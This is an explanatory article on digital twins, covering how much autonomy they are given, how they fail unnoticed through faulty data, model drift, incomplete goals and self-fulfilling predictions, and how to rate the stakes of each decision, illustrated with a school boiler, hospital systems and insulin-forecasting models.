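# Human control and autonomy in digital twins: which decisions need a person

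## What a digital twin is and when it acts on its own

A digital twin is a computer model of one real thing, such as a jet engine, a building or a patient's heart, that takes in data from that thing and informs decisions about it. The real thing is called the twin's physical counterpart. The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 at NASA, during planning work that John Vickers co-led, but the idea is older. For the Apollo missions, NASA ran simulators that took in data from the spacecraft so that people on the ground could judge its condition. Researchers have since built or proposed twins of factories, power grids, farms, tumours and whole cities.

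*The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), from the US National Academies, defines a digital twin as a model that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, is kept up to date with data from that system, can predict, and informs decisions that have some value. The National Academies committee took most of this from a 2020 definition by an aerospace engineering institute. It added the requirement to predict because decisions usually concern situations that nobody has measured yet. It also made two-way exchange central: data flow from the system to the model, and what flows back changes the system or the way people observe it. A simulation of a type of boiler is therefore not a digital twin of the boiler in a particular basement. Several experts told the committee that the term has no agreed definition, and one open disagreement is how much a twin must do without a person.

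### One turn of the loop

For example, a school's classrooms might need to reach 20°C by 8:00 in the morning. The twin senses conditions through thermometers indoors and outdoors and a meter on the boiler. Its model includes an estimate of how fast the building loses heat. At 4:00 the model puts the classrooms at 17°C but the thermometers read 16.2°C, so the twin updates the model by raising the heat-loss estimate until the model matches the readings. It then runs the model forward to predict the effect of several boiler start times. If the boiler starts at 6:00, the rooms stay too cold until 8:45; if it starts at 5:15, they are warm at 8:00. The twin chooses the latest start that meets the target, since that burns the least fuel. The boiler starts at 5:15, the thermometers register the effect, and the cycle begins again.

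People can take part anywhere in this loop, for example by placing the sensors or maintaining the model, but whoever chooses and carries out the actions controls the building. The National Academies allow three arrangements for those two steps: the twin may act directly on its counterpart, advise a person who makes the decision, or share the decision with a person as a team. The speed of the loop also varies. A wind farm's twin may have to steer turbines in real time, whereas an aircraft engine's twin can wait for its update until the plane has landed, and a cancer patient's twin can wait until the next scan. According to the report's later chapter, *Feedback Flow from Virtual to Physical* (National Academies, 2024), "real time" can mean fractions of a second for an automatic controller and minutes or hours for a clinical decision. The same chapter advises defining the person's role early,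 because that role determines which data the twin must deliver, how often, and how much uncertainty is tolerable.

### Able to act, and allowed to act

The most common way to classify these systems is based only on which data flows between the physical system and its digital counterpart are automatic. Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, describe Kritzinger and colleagues' version. In a digital model, people enter the data by hand and the software has no control over the physical system. A digital shadow receives its data automatically, but its output may need human help to change the physical system. In a digital twin, in this strict sense, data flows automatically in both directions. Liu and David add that many products sold as twins are shadows. They also exclude plain closed-loop control, so an ordinary thermostat does not qualify, because it switches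 the heating on and off without a model of the building.

That scheme does not distinguish between a system that cannot control its counterpart and one that is not allowed to. *Infonomics of Autonomous Digital Twins* (David and Bork, 2024), which aims to describe autonomy in human as well as technical terms, defines classes that make this distinction. In Liu and David's explanation of these classes (István David co-wrote both works), a human-supervised twin could control the physical system but does not have permission to. A human-actuated twin lacks the ability to control it, although the task requires this, so it relies on people, for example by issuing work orders.

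In the school, a human-supervised twin is connected to the boiler and adjusts it once the caretaker presses "approve". A human-actuated twin sends the caretaker a message, and he goes down to the basement to adjust the boiler himself. Both normally keep the classrooms equally warm, but the supervised twin is easier to make autonomous. Someone only has to change a setting, and Liu and David name trust as the main obstacle. The actuated twin would first need new equipment, so nobody can make it autonomous by accident or in a hurry.

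### Four roles and five degrees

A single label for the whole twin doesn't show which tasks are automated, because software may do all the measuring but make no decisions. Agrawal, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin*, therefore split the work into four roles. The observer collects and presents data. The analyst interprets the data and judges whether the situation is good or bad. The decision maker weighs the options, and the action executor carries out the choice. A person has to do any part of these roles that the twin does not.

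Each role then gets one of five degrees of automation:

- *Manual*: people do the work without help from the twin.
- *Routine support*: the twin assists by following explicit rules, and the person can bypass it.
- *Routine autonomy*: the twin handles routine cases alone, with people as a backup.
- *Non-routine support*: the twin learns from data and assists where the rules are unclear.
- *Non-routine autonomy*: the twin handles unclear and changing cases alone as well.

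A task is "routine" here if a programmer can write it down as explicit rules, even if it is too hard for a person, such as finding patterns in a million data points. Recognising a cat is not routine, because it is easy for a person but hard to write down as rules.

Agrawal and colleagues use a building's temperature to show that the roles can fall to people and software in many combinations. The school's heating could sit at any of these three places in their grid:

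| Heating twin | Observer | Analyst | Decision maker | Action executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Routine autonomy: logs all readings | Routine support: marks cold rooms for the caretaker to judge | Manual | Manual |
| Advises | Routine autonomy | Routine autonomy: forecasts when rooms will be warm | Routine support: proposes a start time, which the caretaker accepts or changes | Routine autonomy: fires the boiler after approval |
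| Acts alone | Routine autonomy | Routine autonomy | Routine autonomy: sets the start time on ordinary days | Routine autonomy: fires the boiler |

The version that reports is, strictly speaking, a digital shadow, and the version that advises is a human-supervised twin. Even with the version that acts alone, the caretaker still handles a burst pipe or an unplanned closure, because nobody wrote rules for them.

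Moving a twin up the grid, toward more automation, is hard in practice. Agrawal and colleagues follow a construction manager who wanted a twin to prevent cranes from tipping over on soft ground at a wind-turbine site. He first hoped the twin would calculate the soil's capacity on its own in all conditions. His team had no data for soil after heavy rain or snow, so they limited the plan to routine conditions. The developers then told him that no machine-learning model would come near the 99.99% reliability he required. In the end, the twin only collected and prepared routine data, and people did the rest. Even so, the time needed for the calculation fell from about eight weeks to two to three days. Agrawal and colleagues reported that they had not seen many suitable examples of a twin at the top of the grid, with full automation in every role.

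### In, on and out of the loop

The grid does not show whether the caretaker is watching when the twin fires the boiler. Engineers use another set of terms for that. With a human *in the loop*, no action happens until a person approves it or carries it out. With a human *on the loop*, the twin acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. With a human *out of the loop*, the twin acts and nobody watches in time to intervene. The Digital Twin Hub's *Control Layer*, a short wiki entry for people who build twins, puts "in" and "out" at the two ends of a spectrum, and "on" lies between them. An autonomous digital twin chooses actions and carries them out without a person's approval, so a person may be on the loop or out of it.

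Whether a person is on the loop depends largely on timing. A caretaker who reads the boiler log at nine is out of the loop for that morning, however carefully he reads it. If he gets a message at five, understands it and can reach the off switch, he is on the loop, and because a school warms slowly, he has time to change his mind. A similar message about a power line fault might arrive after the damage is done.

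### Must a twin be able to control its counterpart?

Liu and David's definition requires a digital twin to mirror a system in real time, with enough realism, and to be able to control it. Maturity scales, which rank twins by capability, don't require control of every twin but place autonomous action at the highest level. Agrawal and colleagues cite a scale from the software company Autodesk that runs from a visual replica through data collection, prediction and what-if scenarios to a twin that acts on its users' behalf. San, Rasheed and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems*, use a scale from 0 to 5: standalone, descriptive, diagnostic, predictive, prescriptive, autonomous. A level 4 twin ranks possible actions for a person, while a level 5 twin carries them out with minimal supervision, as in their medical example of a system that measures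 glucose and delivers insulin automatically.

San and colleagues write that a descriptive or prescriptive twin, though below the top of such a ladder, may be all that a given purpose requires. They count weather models among the most sophisticated twins in existence, although these stop at prediction because forecasters cannot adjust the weather. They also find most fields well below the top. Healthcare twins mostly describe and diagnose, while manufacturing has reached partial autonomy, largely through fixed rules and conventional controllers.

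The position paper *Missing Dimensions* (Bordeleau and van den Brand, 2026) argues that automated control is not an essential characteristic of a digital twin. It lists four essentials: a two-way data link, a state that stays in step with the counterpart in real time or nearly so, a faithful representation, and the ability to reason about the counterpart through the model. A twin that only monitors, simulates and advises has all four. Bordeleau and van den Brand accept automatic control of a building's ventilation and heating plant, but they want twins to move towards advice as the twins come to represent the people inside.

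The two camps agree that influence must flow back from the twin to its counterpart, but they disagree about whether a person may carry it. The National Academies allow this, saying the flows can be automatic, human-driven or a mixture. Under Liu and David's stricter definition, a human-actuated twin should not count as a twin because it can't control anything, yet they list it as one. The broader definition is more useful for deciding how much a person should control. If a twin must be autonomous by definition, a caretaker with an "approve" button looks like a defect to fix, and the question of whether he should be there is never considered.

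### How many twins act alone

One count suggests that autonomy is already normal. In *Systems of Twinned Systems*, Adesanya, Castro Silva and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on systems that join several twins, such as a production line whose machines each have their own. They searched the peer-reviewed literature in September 2024, screened more than 2,500 records and kept 80 studies. They classed 66 of these (82.5%) as fully autonomous. The rest were six digital shadows, four human-supervised twins, three human-actuated twins and one digital model.

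The figure is good evidence of what researchers design when they connect twins to one another, but weak evidence about twins in actual use. Of the 80 studies, only one described a fully operational system and eight described a prototype in its real setting; the other 71 had got no further than a demonstration. Three had evaluated or validated the reliability of what they built. The review left out unpublished industrial work and twins that are not connected to others.

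The autonomous label is also looser than it sounds. The results table lists the 66 as "Digital Twin", the strict class in which data flows automatically both ways, and the text describes them as capable of independent "monitoring, control, or decision-making". A twin that only monitors, but does so by itself, could fit that description without ever acting on its physical counterpart. In two of the review's tables, the seven studies that treated people as part of the system under study are exactly the seven that Adesanya and colleagues classed as human-supervised or human-actuated. A study that never mentioned an operator may therefore have counted as autonomous by default. Some of the 66 may well have had a person able to switch them off whom the engineers did not think worth describing.

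Digital twins that act on their own are often described but much harder to find in use, and there are two arguments for limiting the autonomy of some of them. The first is a prediction that a fully autonomous twin will fail unless people stay involved, because its model will drift from its physical counterpart or encounter a case it does not cover, and a person has to notice. This prediction could be wrong, since automatic checks might catch the errors as well as people do, or people might miss most of them. The second is a design principle that human control should increase with the stakes, meaning how bad a wrong decision would be, how many people it would affect, and whether anyone could undo it. On that principle, a school's boiler can have more autonomy than a device that doses a drug. Yet San and colleagues give automatic insulin delivery as their example of a medical twin that already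 acts on its own.

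## How a digital twin fails when nobody checks it

The argument that an autonomous twin needs people has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every twin simplifies its physical counterpart.
2. Some of the resulting errors do not show in the twin's own model and data.
3. An autonomous twin turns its errors into actions.
4. A person can notice some of those errors.
5. Therefore a person should stay involved.

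Digital twins simplify the systems they represent. The National Academies committee wrote that a twin "cannot replace reality", and it found that trusted, highly detailed models are often too slow for the decisions they must support. Developers then use a surrogate, a faster approximation of the detailed model. A twin that must act within seconds may therefore simplify more than one that advises a person overnight.

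The third premise is true by the definition of an autonomous twin. It remains open whether errors stay hidden from the twin itself and whether a person would see them. The conclusion also needs an unlisted assumption, that no machine could notice the same errors as well as a person could.

Few autonomous twins are in service, so most of the evidence about their failures comes from analysis and simulation. The two incidents below involve other kinds of automatic control.

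### Wrong, late or forged data

Suppose someone moves a classroom thermometer to a spot above a computer that runs day and night, where it reads 3°C too high. At 8:00 it shows 20°C when the room is at 17°C. The twin lowers its estimate of the room's heat loss until its model matches the readings, so the boiler starts later the next day. The caretaker's screen shows no fault because the forecast matches the measurement, but anyone who walks into the room will notice that the children are wearing coats.

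*Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support* (Vallée, 2026) describes the general problem. A twin can't observe a patient's condition directly, so it infers the condition from readings, using an assumption about how the two are related. If a sensor drifts, or if staff take measurements mainly when they are worried, the inferred condition moves away from the real one. The twin can still forecast the next readings well, because its model now fits the readings rather than the patient's condition.

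Late data cause similar trouble. If the school's readings arrive an hour late, the boiler keeps running for an hour after the rooms are warm. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza, 2026) lists network outages and sensor faults among the reasons a twin stops matching its physical counterpart, and warns that the errors can spread through connected systems. The paper is a review of earlier reviews, so it summarizes researchers' concerns and gives no failure rates.

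The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much harm one bad sensor can do, although its flight-control software was not a digital twin. Two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. Each plane had a second such sensor, but the software did not compare their readings.

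Attackers can also forge the data. Lam and colleagues describe how attackers might alter readings on the way to the twin, impersonate the twin, or slip a malicious update into its software, and how an insider might tamper with the model itself. A skilled attacker can hide the attack from anyone watching the screen. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, recorded normal readings at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant and replayed them while it interfered with the centrifuges, so operators who relied on their displays saw a healthy plant. A person can help catch this kind of attack by inspecting the machines. But Lam and colleagues point out that people also give attackers a way in, because staff fall for phishing emails.

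### A model that no longer fits

Model drift is error that grows in a twin because its physical counterpart has changed and its model has not. Regular updates do not always prevent it, because they can only change the numbers the model contains. Suppose limescale weakens the school's boiler. The rooms warm up more slowly than the twin predicted, and if the heat-loss estimate is the only adjustable number, the update raises it. The forecasts are then right again until the weather changes. On the first mild morning the boiler starts too late, because the twin predicts less heat loss and therefore a faster warm-up than the weakened boiler can deliver.

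In medicine, Vallée argues, small biases from delayed observations, missing data or unrecorded changes in the patient can accumulate in the same way. The twin's output stays consistent and confident while its estimate drifts from the patient's real condition, and its short-term forecasts may remain acceptable under the usual treatment. The error becomes apparent when the treatment changes, or when staff start measuring more or less often. A person may know about the cause long before that. For example, the caretaker has heard the boiler making a new noise since November, and a nurse knows that the patient has stopped taking a drug. Vallée's argument is theoretical and does not establish how common drift is, but it suggests testing for drift by giving the twin fewer or incomplete measurements, or data from a different treatment regime, and checking whether its estimates stay stable.

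The school's twin can also go wrong when the building is unchanged but the conditions are new. Many different models can fit the same past data and disagree widely outside its range. If the twin has data from three winters in which the temperature never fell below −5°C, its forecast for a night at −15°C is a guess. The National Academies committee wants users to know the ranges within which a twin is reliable, and notes that one twin may represent some physical behaviours well and others badly. Rare events are especially hard to simulate by random sampling, because it takes an enormous number of runs.

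Simple software can flag some unfamiliar conditions, such as an outdoor temperature lower than any on record, but other conditions don't appear in the data. If decorators leave every window open on a night of ordinary weather, the twin has no window sensors to detect it, so the first sign is that the building cools much too fast. The caretaker who let the decorators in could have predicted this. The construction manager who restricted his crane twin to routine soil made the same kind of judgement before anyone had built the twin.

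### A goal that leaves something out

The school's twin burns as little fuel as it can while getting the classrooms to 20°C by 8:00. Its goal doesn't include preventing damp, so it lets the building go very cold at weekends, and after two winters there is mould behind the cupboards. The twin's own measures still look good, because fuel use is low and the rooms are warm on time. The problem shows up as a complaint about something nobody measures. The forecasts were right, so a more accurate model would not help, and someone has to say what else matters to the school.

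Vallée describes a medical twin that improves a marker that is easy to measure over a short period but makes the patient's long-term outcome worse. The National Academies committee warns about twins that developers built to optimise one quantity and later adapted to a decision where other things matter. It also gives the example of a twin that recommends daily chemotherapy infusions, which could overwhelm clinics. These cases are hypothetical, but they could happen without any unusual technical fault if designers forgot something or assumed it would take care of itself.

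### Learning from the results of its own actions

A twin that acts also changes the data it learns from. *Digital Twin AI* (2026), a review of AI methods for twins, describes a factory twin that predicts from vibrations when a machine will fail and schedules maintenance before that happens. If the machine then keeps running, nobody can tell from the records whether it would have failed without the maintenance. A twin that ordered twice as much maintenance as necessary would still have no failures on record.

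van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out a more dangerous case. In their hypothetical example, a hospital has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them, because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and it reserves the therapy for patients with good prospects, meaning those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

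As an invented example, suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone received treatment, 80 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group lived for six months. Under the new policy, 80 of the slow group still survive, but only 30 of the untreated fast group do. Twenty more people die within six months, yet the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. Its AUC, the usual score for this, rises from 0.66 to 0.75. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the poor prospects of patients with fast tumours will look even more certain.

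van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this is no freak result. They studied a simple setting with two groups of patients, a policy that previously treated everyone or no one, and a new policy that treats only patients with a good predicted outcome. If the treatment helps both groups, the AUC never falls after the change. When the hospital used to treat everyone, the change is harmful, because one group loses a treatment that works. When it used to treat no one, the change is beneficial. The accuracy score alone therefore cannot distinguish harm from benefit. In numerical experiments with what they considered reasonable values, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

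To detect this failure, someone has to think of comparing patients with similar patients from before the model came into use, and look for a group that does worse. A doctor who approves treatments one at a time would probably not see the pattern, and in the example people carry out every harmful decision.

### Twins of people with type 1 diabetes

In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (October 2026), Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues found hidden errors of this kind in models of real patients. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to take it as a drug. Many wear a sensor that measures their glucose every few minutes. Developers train neural networks on one patient's readings and propose them as twins on which a doctor could test a dose. The researchers examined whether networks that forecast glucose also respond sensibly to insulin.

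The team used two existing datasets, one from the University of Manchester, where 13 of 17 participants had sufficiently complete data, and OhioT1DM, with 12 participants. They settled their methods on the Manchester data before running them on the Ohio data. They trained separate networks for each patient on the first 60% of that patient's record, used the next 20% to choose the best version, and tested on the last 20%. To rule out lucky results, they trained every network five times from different random starting points, producing 750 trained networks in all.

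A network received the last six hours of data on glucose, insulin, carbohydrates and time of day, and forecast the glucose level five minutes ahead. For a two-hour forecast it took its own output as the next reading and repeated the step 24 times. Ibrahim and colleagues compared six designs:

- The *plain* network learned only to forecast accurately.
- The *guided* network also incurred a penalty in training whenever more insulin raised its forecast or more carbohydrate lowered it. In addition, the training procedure hid some glucose readings at random ("masking") so that the network would rely more on the other data.
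- Four variants of the guided network each lacked one ingredient: the direction penalty, the masking, or the running estimate of how much insulin or how much carbohydrate was still active in the body.

They added two simple baselines, a linear regression and a forecast that glucose would stay at its last reading.

To test the response to insulin, they took ten moments from each patient's test data, added 2, 4, 6, 10 or 15 units of insulin in simulation, and ran the network two hours forward. The slope in the table is the change in predicted glucose for each extra unit, which should be negative because insulin lowers glucose. The errors, in milligrams per decilitre, are root-mean-square errors, a measure of typical error size that gives large misses extra weight. For comparison, the target range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre.

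| Forecasting method | Manchester error at 5 / 30 / 60 / 120 min | Insulin slope, Manchester | Ohio error at 5 / 30 / 60 / 120 min | Insulin slope, Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value held | 6.6 / 25.1 / 41.1 / 58.9 | none possible | 6.7 / 24.1 / 39.5 / 58.4 | none possible |
| Linear regression | 6.2 / 23.2 / 36.9 / 52.6 | not reported | 6.0 / 21.7 / 43.6 / 89.1 | not reported |
| Plain network | 6.6 / 25.4 / 43.0 / 64.2 | −1.98 | 5.9 / 22.2 / 40.2 / 67.9 | −0.52 |
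| Guided network | 8.2 / 28.2 / 46.3 / 69.3 | −5.24 | 13.2 / 33.7 / 52.1 / 72.5 | −3.37 |
| Guided, no direction penalty | 8.5 / 28.3 / 45.5 / 66.4 | +0.07 | 13.7 / 33.7 / 51.7 / 73.0 | +1.70 |
| Guided, no masking | 6.9 / 27.7 / 49.0 / 75.0 | −7.06 | 6.3 / 28.4 / 54.5 / 88.1 | −7.27 |
| Guided, no active-insulin estimate | 7.4 / 27.6 / 44.6 / 66.0 | −2.75 | 11.6 / 32.2 / 51.6 / 72.2 | −1.52 |
| Guided, no active-carbohydrate estimate | 8.0 / 27.8 / 45.1 / 67.0 | −5.85 | 12.2 / 33.0 / 50.9 / 72.2 | −3.57 |

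At 60 and 120 minutes, holding the last value beat every neural network in both groups, partly because the networks had trained on five-minute steps and then had to forecast two hours ahead. When the team retrained the plain network on longer forecasts, its two-hour error fell to 60.1 in Manchester and 63.5 in Ohio, which was still no better than holding the last value. When the team added sleep, heart rate and step counts for ten Manchester patients, the average five-minute error rose from 8.94 to 10.37.

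Predicting that the last value will not change is useless for choosing a dose, because the forecast is the same for no insulin and for a lethal amount. But anyone who picked a twin by its two-hour forecast error would have preferred this method to all six networks.

Insulin lowers glucose, but the network without the direction penalty predicted on average that more insulin would raise it. The Manchester average of +0.07 is practically zero, however, and results varied a great deal between patients. The counts for individual patients are clearer. This network predicted the wrong direction for 6 of 13 people in Manchester and 5 of 12 in Ohio, compared with three in each group for the plain network, and one in Manchester and none in Ohio for the full guided network. In a simulated overdose of 15 units for one patient from each group, the network without the penalty predicted that glucose would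 rise above the healthy range.

Ibrahim and colleagues point to a likely cause. People take insulin when their glucose is high or rising, so in the records insulin often comes before high glucose. A network that learns this association can forecast glucose reasonably well. But if it controlled an insulin pump, it could withhold insulin from a patient who needed it and give it to one whose glucose was already low. Nobody connected the network to a pump, and the team presents its test as a way to screen models before use.

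The study covers only 25 people and one type of network, with each network trained on a single patient and fed its own forecasts. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore do not claim that holding the last value would beat newer designs that forecast two hours in one step. Their test checks the direction of the response but not its size, and in Manchester the strength of the guided network's response had no clear relation to how sensitive each patient was to insulin. The guided network was significantly better than the plain one only in Ohio. The study still supports the premise that some errors do not show in a twin's ordinary performance figures. It gives less support to the idea that a supervisor would notice them, because the researchers found the wrong response with a planned, automated test and not by watching the forecasts.

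### What a good forecast leaves open

A forecast predicts what will happen if people go on acting as they usually do. To choose an action, a twin must predict what would happen if someone took that action, whatever the usual practice. Statisticians write the first quantity as E[Y | A = a], the average outcome Y among cases where people happened to take action a. The second is E[Y | do(A = a)], the average outcome if people took action a in every case. The two differ when something unrecorded affects both the choice and the outcome, such as the severity of an illness in Vallée's example. Doctors give the most aggressive treatment to the sickest patients, so a twin that learns from their records may associate the treatment with death even if it saves lives. The twin can still accurately forecast who will die, as long as doctors keep treating patients in the same way. Vallée uses the term "model-induced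 illusion" for simulations like these, which look plausible and well calibrated but mislead anyone who uses them to choose a treatment.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) defines a twin as correct if, for every starting state and every sequence of actions, its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the outcomes that would really follow. The paper then applies a standard result from statistics. If the people in the records sometimes did something other than a given action, the records alone do not determine what that action would have led to, even if there are infinitely many of them. Nobody can therefore certify a twin as correct from such records without further assumptions.

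The records are enough if they come from a randomised trial, because treatments are assigned at random and severity cannot influence the choice. They are also enough if the recorded state and the action fully determine what happens next. That may be a fair assumption for some simple physical systems, and it is closer to true for a boiler than for a patient.

Ordinary records can still prove a twin wrong. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 80 of 100 similar patients and 60 of the 80 recovered. If all 100 had received it, between 60 and 80 would have recovered, depending on how many of the other 20 would have recovered with the drug. A twin that predicts 90 recoveries is therefore wrong, whatever the doctors' reasons for choosing whom to treat, while one that predicts 70 could be right or wrong. The range is narrower when doctors gave the drug to a larger share of patients. Cornish and colleagues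 extended this reasoning to sequences of actions and turned it into a statistical test. They applied the test to a simulator of human physiology, using the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis.

De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues argue in *A digital twin should make a risky claim* (*Nature Physics*, 2026) that this kind of test belongs in the definition of a digital twin. They fear that the term is losing its scientific meaning and want to reserve it for a computational model that people can update, test against interventions and show to fail. By that standard, an accurate forecast record is not enough. A model that predicts glucose will stay at its last value fails because insulin changes glucose.

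Vallée asks for similar evidence but does not make it a condition for calling something a digital twin. A twin that only monitors or forecasts can be judged on its accuracy alone, but one that compares treatments needs more evidence. This position is more practical, because a weather model is useful even though nobody can intervene in the weather. For a twin that acts on its counterpart, both positions require someone to have tested what happens when people follow its recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one such test, a six-month randomised trial in which twins helped to adjust the settings of automated insulin delivery every two weeks, and the patients' glucose control improved.

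### Checks that do not need a person

A caretaker who looks at the twin's dashboard from home sees the misplaced thermometer's reading of 20°C. He has no information that the twin lacks, so his approval adds nothing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks, says that "human in the loop" can mean setting a goal, approving a plan, watching a process or inspecting the result, and that a person sees different information in each position. It recommends independent sensors and physical inspection for robots and laboratories. It also mentions a research system in which the AI needed an expert's guidance to diagnose a physical failure.

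A second thermometer on another wall is also independent of the first. If each is wrong on one morning in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong on one morning in a million. They can be wrong together more often if they share a weakness, such as a common power supply or a manufacturing fault. A person who reads only the first is still misled on one morning in a thousand.

Designers can also set operating limits that the twin's actions may not cross. A simple thermostat wired straight to the school's boiler could shut it off at 24°C and fire it at 5°C to protect the pipes, whatever the twin had calculated. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026), a design for twins that span several fields, proposes that every command must pass a safety test before it takes effect. If a command failed, the system would switch to a fallback, the simple safe behaviour for times when people have switched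 off or distrust the twin. The options include returning to the last valid state, handing over to a local controller, shutting down safely and human override. These are proposed requirements, not results from a working system.

The repair of the 737 MAX partly followed this approach. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and prevented it from pushing the nose down repeatedly. Pilots also received new training, although each flight that crashed already had two trained pilots in the cockpit.

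Automatic checks suit some failures much better than others:

| Failure | Automatic check that could catch it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or late data | A second sensor; an alarm for old readings | A cause that affects both sensors |
| Tampering | A limit switch with no network connection | An insider who can reach the switch |
| Model drift | An alarm when corrections keep going in the same direction | A change that the update hides in the wrong number |
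| Conditions outside the data | A range check on every input | Anything that no sensor measures |
| Incomplete goal | A limit on the neglected quantity | Harm that nobody has thought of |
| Learning from its own actions | A comparison group that the twin does not control | Effects that nobody chose to record |

One popular arrangement is to involve a person only when necessary. *Digital Twin AI* describes twins that run by themselves and allow human intervention once uncertainty or risk passes a threshold. This saves a lot of human attention, but if the uncertainty figure comes from the twin itself, it will not rise in the cases that matter most, because a twin that has drifted or has a faulty sensor can be wrong while reporting low uncertainty. The alarm has to depend on something outside the twin, such as a second thermometer.

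People are not always a good check either. Lam and colleagues write that people understand context better but may misread the output or react too slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people tend to trust such systems too much.

### What survives of the argument

A digital twin can match its data closely and still be wrong about its counterpart or about the effects of its own actions, so it needs a check that does not depend on its own data and model. For some failures, that check can be a machine. Second sensors, range checks and hard limits can catch many errors, and for a boiler they may be enough for years. The prediction that every fully autonomous twin will fail without people is therefore too strong. The evidence that twins can have hidden errors is better, though it consists mostly of proofs and simulations.

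People are still needed where nobody has yet written down what to check. Someone has to decide what the twin should achieve, notice harm that no sensor measures, and arrange trials to show whether its actions work. None of this requires a person to approve each action, and approving actions based only on the twin's own screen is among the weakest forms of involvement. An independent thermostat and a caretaker who regularly walks through the classrooms would protect the school better than an "approve" button on the caretaker's phone.

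## Rating the stakes, and what the law requires at each level

Independent checks take money and attention, so an organisation has to choose which of a twin's decisions to check. Suppose one twin runs a hospital building. It dims the corridor lights, schedules the cleaning, sets the ventilation in the operating theatres and chooses which circuits get generator power first in a power cut. If managers rate the whole twin by its most dangerous task, an engineer will have to approve every dimmed light, and someone who approves hundreds of trivial changes a day will hardly read the one that matters. If they rate it by its typical task, nobody will check how it allocates generator power.

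The hospital therefore has to rate each decision separately and take the circumstances into account. Halving the airflow in an empty operating theatre saves energy, but doing so during a hip replacement could lead to the patient getting an infection.

A twin may also be trustworthy for one decision but not for another. The UK government's guidance *Digital Twin (official)* (2025) includes this in its definition. Data must flow in a timeframe that suits the required decisions, and the twin must match its counterpart within a "validation envelope", the range of conditions for which its accuracy holds. The hospital's twin could be well inside that envelope for lighting but far outside it for air quality.

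### Five factors

Severity is the first thing to rate, and the worst plausible outcome is a useful measure of it. Most ventilation errors cause no harm, so the average outcome would hide the serious ones. The worst imaginable outcome doesn't help either, because even a dim corridor could conceivably lead to a death.

The number of people affected depends on how long an error lasts. A fault during one operation exposes one patient. If the same fault affects eight theatres with five operations a day each, and nobody notices for 15 working days, it exposes 600.

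Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. If the lights are too dim, staff can turn them back up, but if an artificial hip becomes infected, surgeons may have to remove it. Harm can also be irreversible without injuring anyone, for example if a museum's twin lets the air dry out and a medieval panel painting splits.

It also matters whether the people at risk agreed to take that risk. Their consent affects who is entitled to take it, though not how severe the harm would be. A patient who chooses automated insulin delivery accepts some danger for a benefit to herself. A surgical patient has agreed to the operation, but nobody asked him whether he would risk an infection for an energy-saving scheme whose savings go to the hospital.

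The last factor is how soon a mistake would show. Wound infections can take weeks to appear, and hospitals commonly count those that develop within 30 days of an operation, or 90 days for some implants. Installing an alarm on the theatre's air pressure would lower the stakes without improving the twin, because it would reveal many ventilation faults within minutes.

| Decision | Worst plausible harm | People exposed | Can staff undo it? | Did those at risk agree? | When a mistake shows | Stakes |
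|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim the corridor lights | A fall | A few passers-by | Usually | No | At once | Low |
| Schedule the cleaning | An infection spreads on a ward | Dozens | They can clean again, but some patients are already ill | No | Days to weeks | Medium |
| Set theatre ventilation during surgery | A deep infection, possibly fatal | Every surgical patient until someone notices | Often not | To the surgery, not to the setting | Minutes with an alarm, weeks without | High |
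| Choose which circuits get emergency power first | Deaths in theatres and intensive care | The whole hospital | No | No | Seconds | Very high |

These ratings are judgements, and another hospital could reasonably choose different ones. Cleaning ranks above lighting partly because its errors stay hidden for longer. Emergency power ranks highest even though its errors show within seconds, because quick discovery helps only if there is still time to act. It is therefore safer to let severity set a minimum rating, which the other factors can raise, than to score each column and add up the scores. In a total, several good scores could offset a possible death.

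The table does not show how likely the twin is to be wrong. That likelihood depends on the model, the sensors and the operating limits, and it can change with every update, whereas the consequences of a failed generator stay much the same. Deciding when human review is worthwhile requires both the likelihood of an error and its consequences.

### ASME V&V 40: how much proof a model needs

Engineers already have a method for matching effort to stakes. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models that serve as evidence about medical devices. "V&V" stands for verification and validation. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, explain the process. The standard was not written for buildings, but the theatre ventilation can illustrate its steps:

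1. *State the question of interest.* If the ventilation runs at half speed overnight, will theatre 3 be fit for surgery at 8:00?
2. *Define the context of use*, meaning what the model contributes to the answer and what other evidence there is. The twin might settle the matter alone, or it might make a forecast that a technician checks at 7:30 by measuring the air pressure and flow.
3. *Rate the model risk.* This combines the model's influence on the decision, compared with the other evidence, and the consequence of deciding wrongly.
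4. *Set credibility goals.* The higher the model risk, the more proof the model needs.
5. *Collect the proof.* Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its output with measurements and estimates the uncertainty in both. The team also has to show that the test conditions resemble the intended use.
6. *Judge whether the proof is sufficient* for that use.

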